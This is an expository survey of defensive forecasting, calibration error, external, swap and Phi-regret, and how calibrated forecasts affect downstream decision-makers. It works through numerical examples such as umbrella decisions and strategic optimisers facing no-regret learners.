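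If a bettor's stake varies continuously with the forecast, and the bettor buys at some forecasts and sells at others, then the stake must be zero at some forecast in between. Forecaster announces that forecast. Vovk and colleagues point out that against this adversary the defensive forecasts converge to 0.5, so nobody who reads forecasts to a finite number of decimal places can detect the pattern in the long run.

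How much the continuity requirement excludes is partly conjecture. Vovk and colleagues suggest that every natural result of classical probability theory yields a continuous strategy for Skeptic. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk defends a similar restriction on the prediction rules a learner competes with by noting that many people consider continuity necessary for computability.

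Forecaster can also deal with jumps by randomising, as Vovk and Shafer showed. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) generalises their result and derives it from the continuous lemma by "smearing" Skeptic's stake into a continuous function of the forecast. The bettor above stakes +1 at a forecast of 0.49 and −1 at 0.51. A straight line between these stakes crosses zero halfway, so Forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts. Skeptic's expected gain is then 0.01 whether or not it rains, and it falls to 0.001 if the forecasts are 0.499 and 0.501.

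Forecaster can therefore halve the permitted expected gain every day by choosing ever closer values, which keeps the total expected gain as small as Forecaster likes. Reality must decide the weather before seeing the result of the toss. Skeptic could still be lucky, so Vovk lets Forecaster bet against the random number generator, also without going into debt. He proves that Skeptic's capital never exceeds Forecaster's by more than a small percentage chosen in advance. Skeptic can then become rich only if Forecaster does too, which would be evidence that the generator is faulty.

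Vovk credits the continuous lemma to Leonid Levin, who proved it in 1976 in the language of tests for randomness. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster rediscovered it in a 2004 paper on deterministic calibration. Akimichi Takemura also rediscovered it, after hearing Shafer give a talk in Tokyo. Levin's version also covers more than two outcomes, where a fixed-point or minimax theorem replaces the search for a zero.

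### What else follows from the lemma

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives many known results in online learning from one rule. The forecaster keeps a vector of accumulated errors and chooses each forecast so that, whatever happens, the new error vector has an inner product of at most zero with the accumulated one. As in Blackwell's proof, the squared length of the accumulated vector then grows each day by no more than the squared length of that day's errors, so after $T$ days its length is at most of order $\sqrt T$. The guarantee depends on which errors the forecaster tracks.

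With a suitable list, an agent's total loss is close to what it would expect if each outcome were drawn at random with the announced probability. An agent that always takes the best action for that probability has a regret of at most $2B\sqrt{2T}$ against any fixed action after T rounds, where B is the most that the outcome can change any action's loss. For B = 1 and a million rounds, this is about 2,800. The argument requires the chosen action's loss to vary continuously with the forecast, which excludes a yes-or-no choice that flips at 0.5 and has a loss of 1 whenever it is wrong.

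Adding two kernels combines their guarantees, so a single forecaster can keep its smooth calibration error to order $\sqrt T$ and its total squared error within order $\sqrt T$ of the best linear formula's.

To achieve ordinary calibration, the forecaster rounds each defensive forecast at random to a neighbouring grid value. With a spacing of 0.05, for example, 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. On a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ values, the gap at each value is at most of order $T^{2/3}$. The classical guarantee is stronger because it bounds the sum of all the gaps by that order.

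A forecaster that sees the predictions of N experts can keep its total squared error within ½ ln N of the best expert's, no matter how many forecasts it makes. With 1,000 experts, the gap is at most about 3.5. The proof uses a different list, which gives exponentially more weight to experts who are ahead, but the forecaster chooses its forecast by the same search for a zero.

If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, running the forecaster through them once produces a sequence of prediction rules. The expected error of a randomly chosen rule on new cases satisfies the same average bound.

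### Passing the tests and describing the world

One objection is that such forecasts are fitted to the tests and carry little information about the world. Perdomo and Recht give the example of a forecaster who must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is at or below it on 90 per cent of days. The forecaster can do this without any temperature data by naming an absurdly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth.

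Vovk raises a subtler difficulty, which he calls the "puzzle of the iterated logarithm". If rain really is a fair coin toss, an honest forecaster says 0.5 every day. The gap between the sum of its forecasts and the number of wet days will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √N, whereas the defensive forecaster's gap never exceeds ½√N. A forecaster that says 0.5 on the first day and then predicts yesterday's weather with certainty has a gap of exactly ½ every day. Both do better than the true probabilities on this test, yet Vovk has little doubt that the true probabilities are more useful, though he leaves open why. The forecaster that repeats yesterday's weather does have a worse Brier score. It is wrong on about half the days, so it scores about 0.5, against 0.25 for the honest forecaster.

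Vovk answers the general objection by arguing that forecasts which agree with reality in the right respects support good decisions, because an agent can use them to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The tests should therefore include whatever matters to the decisions at hand. Perdomo and Recht are more cautious, noting that a defensive forecaster is only as good as the baseline its designer chose, and that no algorithm can guarantee in advance that the baseline fits the data.

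As with Lehrer's forecasts, the objection is much weaker when the aim is only to avoid losing bets. The dependence on a list is still a problem, because a bettor whose strategy Skeptic's mixture does not cover may still win. Levin's theorem also applies to a universal test, which is at least as demanding, up to a constant factor, as every other test in a very broad class. Some forecast passes this test whatever happens, but Peter Gács later showed, for his version of the definition, that such forecasts are not computable in general.

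## External, swap and Phi-regret

Regret compares an agent's results with what it would have achieved under each of a list of alternative rules, such as "always play C" or "play C whenever you would have played A". Adding rules to the list gives a stronger guarantee.

### From fixed actions to swaps

Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, treat the three standard lists for an agent with N actions as one family:

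- External regret uses the N rules of the form "always play b".
- Internal regret uses the N(N − 1) rules of the form "whenever you played a, play b instead", which leave all other choices alone.
- Swap regret uses all $N^N$ ways of giving every action a replacement, which may be the action itself.

For ten actions, the lists contain 10, 90 and ten billion rules. Swap regret is still easy to compute, because the best replacement for each action is a separate question:

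$$\text{Swap regret}_T = \sum_a \max_b \sum_{t:\,a_t=a} \big(u_t(b)-u_t(a)\big).$$

In the following record, external and swap regret come apart:

| Rounds | Agent plays | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 501–1,000 | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent earns 500. Always playing A or always playing B would have earned 250, and always playing C would have earned 500, so the external regret is zero. Replacing every A with C and keeping every B would have earned 750, so the internal and swap regret are both 250.

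Such an example needs at least three actions, because a two-action learner with no external regret also has no swap regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this from the fact that exchanging actions A and B throughout gains exactly the sum of what always playing A and always playing B would gain.

Internal regret can be small just because there are many actions. If an agent picks uniformly among 100 actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing one action with another affects only one round in a hundred, so its internal regret is at most 0.01 a round, however badly it plays. With N actions, swap regret can be up to N times larger than internal regret.

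The list of rules cannot grow without limit. Suppose it included every sequence of actions, so that a rule could name a different action in each round. An adversary could give a reward of 1 to whichever action the agent was least likely to play and 0 to the rest. The agent's expected reward would be at most 1/N per round, while some rule on the list would get 1 every round.

Less extreme lists of replacement rules are feasible, including lists with rules that apply only on certain rounds, such as those after a wet day. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) gives an algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt{TN\log(MK)}$ against K replacement rules combined with M conditions on when they apply. With ten actions, a thousand rules, a thousand conditions and a million rounds, the regret is about 0.012 per round, ignoring constants.

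Phi-regret generalizes external and swap regret by allowing any set Φ of rules that transform the agent's play. These rules can depend on the probabilities with which the agent chose, not just on the action it drew. Suppose action A has a payoff of 1 and B has a payoff of 0 on odd rounds, and the reverse on even rounds. An agent that plays A with probability 0.6 on odd rounds and 0.4 on even rounds has an expected payoff of 0.6 a round. No fixed replacement of A by B or B by A would help, so its swap regret is zero. But a rule that changes the 60–40 mixture to playing A for certain, and the 40–60 mixture to playing B for certain, would raise its payoff to 1 a round.

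Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues (2021) proved in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* that replicator dynamics, a continuous-time version of exponential weights, minimises this strongest form of regret in generic games between two players with two actions each. Their theorem requires both players to use replicator dynamics, so it guarantees nothing against an arbitrary adversary.

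### Swap regret as coherence

In the 1,000-round record, a middleman could profit from the agent's choices by paying it what A would have earned whenever it chooses A, and playing C instead. The agent still collects its 500, and the middleman keeps 250. Swap regret is the most that a middleman could have gained with any fixed rule for replacing each action. A middleman who must play the same action in every round can gain at most the external regret, which is zero here.

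When swap regret is zero, each action earned at least as much on the rounds where the agent used it as any alternative would have. The action is therefore a best reply to the frequencies of outcomes on those rounds, so someone who held these frequencies as beliefs and maximised expected payoff could have chosen it.

The beliefs behind different actions, weighted by how often the agent used each action, average to the overall frequencies of outcomes. The record thus looks like that of a Bayesian who has one prior, receives a private signal before each round, and picks the best action given the updated belief. Zero external regret guarantees only that the agent did at least as well as this Bayesian would have done without signals.

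In the example, an expected-utility maximiser would never play A, whatever its beliefs. If the first set of payoffs has probability q, A's expected payoff is q/2 and C's is q, so C is better unless q is zero, in which case B is best. Yet the agent with zero external regret plays A half the time.

A general theorem in Blum and Mansour's chapter bounds how often an agent plays dominated actions, given its swap regret. An action is ε-dominated if some alternative has a payoff at least ε higher whatever the other players do. Each use of such an action adds at least ε to swap regret, so an agent with swap regret R after T rounds has played ε-dominated actions in at most a fraction R/(εT) of rounds. If R is 5,000 after a million rounds, the agent has played 0.1-dominated actions at most 5 per cent of the time.

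Low external regret alone does not ensure that an agent avoids dominated actions. If B paid 0.6 and C paid 0.1 in the second half of the example, the agent and "always C" would both earn 550, even though C would pay at least 0.1 more than A in every round. Some procedures for external regret, including exponential weights, do avoid dominated actions.

This is weaker coherence than de Finetti's, because the beliefs are reconstructed after the fact and the agent need not hold them or use them to choose. Like external regret, swap regret does not account for how an adaptive adversary would have responded to different play.

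### One learner for each action

Blackwell's theorem yields a learner with no swap regret if the payoff vector has one coordinate for each pair of actions. Blum and Mansour's reduction is more flexible, because it converts any procedure with no external regret into one with no swap regret. It runs N copies of the procedure, one for each action, and copy a is responsible for ensuring that no replacement for a would have been much better. In every round:

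1. Each copy recommends odds for all N actions. These form the rows of a matrix Q.
2. The agent finds odds p that satisfy p = pQ. Mathematicians call p a stationary distribution of Q, and one always exists.
3. The agent draws its action from p.
4. When the payoffs arrive, the agent credits copy a with all of them, multiplied by $p_a$.

Here is one round in which A, B and C pay 0.5, 0 and 1:

| Copy | Recommended odds of A, B, C | Its weight in p | Credited payoffs of A, B, C | Copy earns |
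|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 0.15 |
| B | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 0.15 |
| C | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 0.20 |

The agent plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its expected earnings are 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.5. The copies also earn 0.5 in total. These totals always agree, because drawing an action from p is equivalent to picking a copy with probabilities p and then following its recommendation.

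The rest of the proof adds up the copies' guarantees. Over the whole run, copy a earns at least as much as any fixed action would have earned from the payoffs credited to that copy, minus the copy's regret. The fixed action's total is what the agent would have received by playing that action whenever it played a. Added together, the guarantees show that the agent earns at least as much as it would have under any swap rule, minus the copies' total regret.

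If each copy has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, the total is of order $N\sqrt{T\log N}$. Blum and Mansour improve this to $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ by using the fact that each copy's regret grows only with the square root of the total credited to it, and these credits sum to at most $T$ across all copies.

The stronger guarantee takes longer to achieve. With 1,000 actions, reducing average regret to 0.1 takes about 690 rounds for external regret and 690,000 for swap regret, ignoring constants.

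Blum and Mansour also prove that regret of order $\sqrt{TN}$ is unavoidable if the adversary reacts to the actions that the agent draws. Their adversary makes an action worthless once the agent has played it about 8T/N times, so the agent must keep moving to new ones. Many of the other actions have payoffs decided by coin tosses. Over the rounds in which the agent plays a given action, some alternative usually does better by luck, by an amount of order $\sqrt{T/N}$. Summed over about N actions, these amounts give regret of order $\sqrt{TN}$.

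As with calibration, the best-informed play does not always have the lowest error, which here is swap regret. Suppose all payoffs are fair coin tosses, except that each action in turn has a tiny advantage for T/N rounds. An agent that always plays the favoured action has a swap regret of order $\sqrt{TN \log N}$, because its play in each period is compared with the action that happened to do best in that period. An agent that sticks to one action has a slightly lower expected payoff, but its swap regret is only of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$.

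### Very many actions

The lower bound above depends on measuring regret by the actions the agent draws. If the rules apply to its probabilities instead, so that an agent playing A with probability 0.3 counts as playing 0.3 of A, luck in the draw no longer matters. Blum and Mansour left open whether fewer than N rounds would then be enough.

*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) independently gave almost the same algorithm. It reduces average swap regret to ε within about $(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, which is a power of log N when ε is fixed.

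Dagan and colleagues start from any procedure that reduces average external regret to ε in M rounds. Their algorithm, TreeSwap, runs the procedure at d levels, each on a different timescale. The level 1 learner keeps each of its M choices for $M^{d-1}$ rounds. The level 2 learner keeps each choice for $M^{d-2}$ rounds and restarts whenever level 1 changes, and so on down to level d, which changes its choice every round. In each round, the agent plays the average of the d current choices.

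The proof compares each level with the one below it:

- While level 1 holds a choice, a swap rule can only turn it into some other fixed choice.
- Level 2 makes one full run during that time, so it earns at least as much as any fixed choice, less ε a round.
- Level 1's earnings after the swap are therefore at most level 2's actual earnings plus ε. The same holds for levels 2 and 3, and so on.
- When the levels are added up, almost all the earnings cancel. What remains is at most 1 a round from the last level, plus ε for each comparison.

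Dividing by d gives an average swap regret of at most ε + 1/d over the full run of $M^d$ rounds. The number of actions affects these bounds only through M, so the method also works for some infinite sets of actions.

The improvement is large only when N is enormous. With exponential weights as the basic procedure, d = 4 and ε = 0.25, TreeSwap guarantees an average swap regret of at most 0.5. For a million actions, it needs about $6 \times 10^{11}$ rounds, whereas the older method needs about $5 \times 10^{7}$, ignoring constants. For $10^{100}$ actions, TreeSwap needs about $5 \times 10^{16}$ rounds and the older method about $10^{103}$.

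The exponential dependence on 1/ε is also unavoidable. Peng and Rubinstein prove that an oblivious adversary can force a total swap regret of order T/log T until the number of rounds is roughly as large as the number of actions. Over that range, the lower bound on average swap regret falls only like 1/log T, so squaring the number of rounds halves it. Dagan and colleagues prove a similar bound with an adversary that draws all its payoffs in advance from a distribution that doesn't depend on the learner.

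### Rules for sequential games

Games with several moves or private information can quickly have very large numbers of actions. A player who will receive one of 20 possible hands and must bet or fold has $2^{20}$ actions, about a million, because each action is a plan that specifies what to do with every hand. Swap regret involves rules that can turn any of these plans into any other.

*Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) classifies these rules by how much of the plan they use. A rule's action for one hand may depend on what the plan prescribes for at most k hands, and which hand is checked next may depend on the actions already found. When k = 1, these are the linear rules, such as "with a queen, do what you planned to do with a king". When k equals the number of hands, every rule is included.

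Suppose the agent always folds a queen. Betting it would win 1 when the agent's plan bets exactly one of king and jack, and would lose 1 otherwise. If the four combinations of plans for king and jack are equally common, a linear rule gains nothing, because the plan for either card alone doesn't help predict whether betting the queen would win. A rule that uses both plans gains 0.5 on average whenever the agent holds a queen.

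For N decision points with two actions each, the known guarantees are:

| Rules on the list | Rounds needed for an average regret of ε |
|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial in N, divided by ε² |
| Consult up to k decision points | $N^{O(k)}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Polynomials of degree k | $N^{O(k^3)}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| All swaps | $N^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |

The first three are practical in principle for small k, even when ε is small. The last is polynomial in N only if ε is fixed. For general game trees, the polynomial's exponent also grows with the tree's depth.

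The algorithms for limited lists follow a method by Geoffrey Gordon, Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks (2008). In each round, a learner with no external regret picks a rule from Φ, treating the rules as its actions. The agent then plays a strategy that the rule leaves unchanged. The agent's payoff therefore equals the learner's payoff from that rule, so the learner's external regret over rules equals the agent's Phi-regret. For a linear rule, solving Blum and Mansour's equation p = pQ gives such a strategy.

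A non-linear rule also leaves some strategy unchanged, but that strategy may be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the agent must randomise separately at each decision point, minimising regret is PPAD-hard even for rules of degree 2. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

An agent that randomises over whole plans avoids this difficulty, because it needs only a distribution whose average the rule leaves unchanged. To find one, it starts with any strategy, applies the rule L times, and picks one of the first L strategies at random. Applying the rule changes the average by the gap between the first and last strategies, divided by L. For the rule "do the opposite", the sequence alternates between betting and folding, so the average does not change when L is even.

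### What a strategic opponent can extract

Regret matters differently when the adversary has its own goals. Deng and colleagues study an optimiser who knows the other player is a learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn by publicly committing to odds and letting the learner choose its best reply.

They prove that the optimiser can come arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against a learner with no external regret, provided no action of the learner is weakly dominated. The optimiser plays its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the intended reply is strictly best for the learner. Any other reply would add to the learner's regret, so the learner rarely chooses one.

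Against many learners the optimiser can do better. In this game, each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimiser wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but the learner prefers Middle once the chance of Down exceeds one half. Below one half, the optimiser's expected payoff when the learner plays Right is negative.

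Now suppose the optimiser plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. After 500 rounds, the totals for Left, Middle and Right are 50, −500 and 0. The learner keeps playing Left for about 50 more rounds, until its total falls to 0. It then plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, because Middle's total doesn't climb back to 0 until the end. The optimiser wins 450, or 0.45 a round.

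The learner's total payoff is 0, and always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have given 0. Its external regret is zero, but its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have scored 1 in every round when the learner played Right.

Deng and colleagues prove that in some games an optimiser can beat the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round against every "mean-based" learner, a class that includes exponential weights. Such learners rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below the best. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from auctions, where Mark Braverman and co-authors showed in 2018 that a seller can extract the entire surplus from a bidder who uses a standard learning algorithm.

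Having no swap regret prevents this. Right must be nearly a best reply to the optimiser's odds across the rounds on which the learner plays it, so the optimiser could have committed to those odds and received the same reply. Its average earnings on those rounds therefore can't exceed the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount, and the same holds for every other action. In zero-sum games and games where the learner has only two actions, having no external regret already gives this protection. Hartline notes that the optimiser's advantage can shrink very slowly even as swap regret vanishes.

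Manipulating a learner also takes knowledge and computation. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* that an optimiser may need a number of rounds exponential in its number of actions to find near-Stackelberg play against a mean-based learner. With an accurate simulator of the learner, polynomially many rounds are enough in a large class of games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that computing the best full sequence of play against a given learner is hard, although the Stackelberg value can be computed in polynomial time.

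In sequential and Bayesian games, it's not obvious which form of swap regret gives the same protection. If a player bets half the time with each of two possible hands, the player could be mixing between betting with both hands and betting with neither, or between betting with only the first and betting with only the second. Swap rules treat these two mixtures differently, although the probability of betting with each hand is the same.

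Arunachaleswaran and colleagues resolve this with "profile swap regret". They average the joint play over all rounds and split that average into a weighted mixture of strategy pairs, one strategy for the learner and one for the opponent. For each pair, they calculate how much the learner would gain by switching to its best reply. Profile swap regret is the smallest total gain over all such splits.

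"Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games" proves that a learner in a two-player polytope game is safe from manipulation exactly when its average profile swap regret tends to zero. Computing this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Yet an efficient algorithm based on Blackwell's approachability keeps the regret to order $\sqrt T$ without computing it. An opponent can then gain at most order $\sqrt{dT}$ over the Stackelberg value, where d is the dimension of the game.

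This protection does not automatically extend to several learners facing one optimiser. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimiser may still gain by varying its play over time, even when each learner separately has no swap regret. The learners can prevent this with coordinated algorithms that need no shared randomness, but those algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can combine this joint protection with no external regret unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute.

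## What calibrated forecasts are worth to those who act on them

The learners in the last section learned from their own payoffs. Many agents instead take a probability from someone else, such as a weather service, treat it as true and choose the action with the highest expected payoff, which economists call best-responding to the forecast. An agent who does this has no swap regret if the forecasts are calibrated.

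### Why trust in a calibrated forecast leaves no regret

Suppose a commuter's loss is 0.7 for the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella and 1 for being caught in the rain without it. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home gives an average loss of p, so the commuter carries it when the forecast is above 0.7. If it rains on 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.8, carrying the umbrella on those days gives a loss of 0.7 each day, compared with an average of 0.8 for leaving it at home.

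The general proof, for any payoffs and any number of actions, is equally short:

- On the days with forecast p, the average payoff of an action depends only on how often it rained. If it rained at rate p, each action's average payoff equals the expected payoff that the agent calculated.
- The agent chose the action with the highest expected payoff at p, so no other action would have earned more on those days.
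- A swap rule replaces an action on every day the agent used it, which may cover several forecast values. It gains nothing at any of them, so it gains nothing overall.

The theorem goes back to Foster and Vohra in the late 1990s. Its converse also holds, so if forecasts are miscalibrated, some agent who trusts them has swap regret.

Now suppose it rained at rate q on the days with forecast p. The advantage of another action over the chosen one changes linearly with the rate of rain, and at p it is zero or negative. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it can change by at most 2 as the rate goes from 0 to 1, so at q it is at most 2|q − p|. Summing over all days shows that swap regret is at most twice the calibration error. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove the corresponding bound, with a factor of 4, for payoffs between −1 and 1.

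For the umbrella, the factor is 1. The ten-day record used earlier, which had a calibration error of 1.4, gives the commuter these costs:

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Commuter's choice | Cost | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | leave | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | leave | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | carry | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Revising the reply to each forecast separately would reduce the commuter's loss by 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The commuter's swap regret is only 0.1, because a swap rule must make the same change on all seven days without an umbrella, and carrying one on all seven would have raised the loss on those days from 3 to 4.9. A neighbour whose loss from carrying an umbrella is only 0.3 is no worse off for trusting the same forecasts.

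In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) explain that a traveller in a strange city can act on calibrated forecasts using a personal threshold, whether 20, 70 or 99 per cent, without learning the local forecaster's habits. They also describe an online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than its sales model forecast because the model was uncalibrated. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the team dropped the habit.

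### Good scores and bad decisions

A forecaster with a good Brier score may still mislead some users. This example adapts one from Kleinberg and colleagues. Half of 1,000 days are wet, and the forecaster always announces 0 or 1 and is right on 80 per cent of both wet and dry days. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5. Suppose a user counts carrying an umbrella as a loss of 0.1 and getting wet as a loss of 1. If they trust the forecasts, they carry the umbrella on 500 days and get wet on 100 others, for a total loss of 150. If they carried it every day, they would lose only 100.

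For every bounded proper scoring rule, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that score essentially as well as the best constant forecast under that rule but leave some other agent with regret proportional to T.

### Low external regret for everyone

They therefore define U-calibration error as the largest external regret of any agent who trusts the forecasts:

$$\sup_u \Big[\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a,y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_u(p_t),y_t)\Big],$$

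where u ranges over all payoff functions with values between −1 and 1, and $a_u(p)$ is the best reply to forecast p under u. Calibration error bounds this quantity, up to the factor of 4, but it can be much larger. If a forecaster says 0.25 on every dry day and 0.75 on every wet one, the calibration error is 0.25 a day. The U-calibration error is zero, because everyone does at least as well as they would with a constant forecast.

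Umbrella decisions are also central to achieving low U-calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any decision about a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of umbrella decisions with different thresholds. A forecaster that keeps regret low at every threshold therefore keeps it low for all agents, though the bound is twice as large.

Their forecaster draws each day's number at random from around the frequency of rain so far. If it has rained at rate r over n days, the probability that the forecast is at most v is

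$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2n(v-r)/\sqrt T}}.$$

Exponential weights, run separately for a person with threshold v, would have left the umbrella at home with exactly this probability. One random number is therefore enough to run the right learning algorithm for every threshold at once. If the horizon is a million days and it has rained on 30 per cent of days so far, about three quarters of the forecasts fall between 0.2 and 0.4 after 10,000 days, and between 0.29 and 0.31 after 100,000.

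The expected U-calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate even for a forecaster who knows the agent's payoffs. This is a lower rate than any forecaster can guarantee for calibration error. Over a million days it gives an error of 1,000, ignoring constants. With $K$ outcomes, the forecaster keeps each agent's expected regret to order $K\sqrt T$, while the calibrated forecasters used for comparison guarantee order $T^{K/(K+1)}$. For ten outcomes and a million days, these bounds are 10,000 and about 285,000, again ignoring constants.

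### What U-calibration gives up

An agent with two actions gives up almost nothing, since low external regret then implies low swap regret. With three actions the difference matters. Take these costs:

| | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| No cover | 0 | 1 |
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Heavy coat | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Someone who trusts the rain forecasts takes the umbrella at 0.25, for an expected loss of 0.175, and the coat at 0.75, for 0.275. If the 0.25 forecasts fall on 500 dry days and the 0.75 forecasts on 500 wet days, the total loss is 50 + 100 = 150. Always taking the umbrella, the best single choice, would have given a loss of 250, so there is no external regret. But going without cover on the 500 dry days would have reduced the loss by 50.

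Only calibrated forecasts remove swap regret for everyone who acts on them. Kleinberg and colleagues consider an agent who must name a probability and whose loss is the squared distance between that probability and the outcome. Over T rounds, this agent's swap regret is T times the calibration term of the Brier score, so if calibration error grows in proportion to T, the regret does too.

Whether full calibration matters depends on what determines the outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues see no obvious benefit from it when the forecasts concern the weather, which people's decisions do not affect. If the forecasts concern another player's moves, swap regret exposes the agent to manipulation.

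### Low swap regret for everyone

Swap regret can fall faster than calibration error. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, by Roth and Shi, aims to guarantee low swap regret to agents whose payoffs the forecaster does not know. Hu and Wu report that its bound is of order $|A|\sqrt{T\log T}$ for an agent with $|A|$ actions. The bound is weak for agents with many actions and does not apply to agents with infinitely many.

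Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, remove the dependence on the number of actions. Their Calibration Decision Loss is the largest average swap regret of any agent who trusts the forecasts and has payoffs between 0 and 1. Equivalently, it is the most such an agent could gain on average if each forecast were replaced by the frequency of rain on the days it was issued. They give an efficient randomised forecaster that keeps the expected loss to order $\log T/\sqrt T$ a day, or $\sqrt T\log T$ in total. If each outcome is a fair coin toss, any forecaster has an expected total loss of at least order $\sqrt T$, so their bound is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

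Their guarantee escapes the lower bound for calibration error because a small forecast error harms an agent only if it changes the agent's choice. Suppose a forecaster uses 1,000 evenly spaced values, each on 1,000 of a million days, and the frequency of rain at each value differs from the forecast by 0.032. The calibration error is about 32,000. Now suppose an agent loses 0.5 by carrying an umbrella and 1 by getting wet. The forecasts can lead the agent to the wrong choice only at the 63 or so values within 0.032 of 0.5. At most of those values the two choices have nearly the same expected loss, so the agent's total extra loss is at most about 1,000.

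Thresholds differ between agents, but an agent with payoffs between 0 and 1 can't have high stakes at every threshold. Hu and Wu split every decision into umbrella decisions and show that in such an example no agent loses more than order $\sqrt T$. Their forecaster therefore uses about $\sqrt T$ values, far more than the $T^{1/3}$ that suit calibration error, and keeps the gap at a value used $n$ times to about $\sqrt n$.

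The drawback is that the numbers are less reliable. Calibration Decision Loss is at least the square of the average calibration error and at most twice that error, so if one tends to zero, the other does too. But a loss of 0.001 a day can occur with an average calibration error of 0.032. A bettor who picks a side separately at each of the 1,000 values in the example would win 32,000, even though no decision-maker loses anything close to that.

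Agents whose choices vary gradually with the forecast can do better. If an agent names a number and its loss is the squared error, a gap of $\sqrt n$ over n days adds about 1 to the loss, whatever n is, so m forecast values add about m. Rounding to m values adds about $T/m^2$ over T days. These amounts are equal at $m = T^{1/3}$, where each is 100 for a million days. Luo, Senapati and Sharan, in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, credit Fishelson and co-authors (2025) with a guarantee of this order, up to logarithms, for all bounded proper scoring rules that are smooth in a certain sense. The guarantee applies to the probabilities with which the forecaster draws its numbers, not to the numbers drawn.

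### Users who respond smoothly

Smooth calibration error treats nearby forecasts as the same, which suits only some users. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who says 50.01 per cent on half of the days, all dry, and 49.99 per cent on the other half, all wet. The smooth calibration error is about 0.0001 a day, but anyone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 per cent makes the wrong choice every day.

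The damage comes from the sudden switch at the threshold. Suppose the commuter with a cost of 0.7 carries the umbrella with a probability f(p) that rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.6 to 1 at 0.8. What they would have saved by never carrying it is

$$\sum_t f(p_t)(0.7-y_t) = \sum_t f(p_t)(0.7-p_t) + \sum_t f(p_t)(p_t-y_t).$$

- The first sum is the cost of hesitating. Only forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7 add to it, by at most 0.0125 a day.
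- The second sum is what a bettor wins by selling f(p) rain tickets at each forecast. Because f has a slope of 5, this is at most five times the smooth calibration error. With Vovk's bound of 816, it comes to about 4,080 over a million days.

The same reasoning applies to the regret for having left the umbrella at home. Forecast errors therefore add only order $\sqrt T$ to the regret of a user who already responds this gradually, and the rest comes from responding gradually.

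*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration (2025)* has a bound of the same form for agents who choose among any number of actions, each with a probability that grows exponentially, at rate η, in its expected payoff. With |A| actions, the hesitation term is (ln |A| + 1)/η, which is 0.017 for two actions and η = 100.

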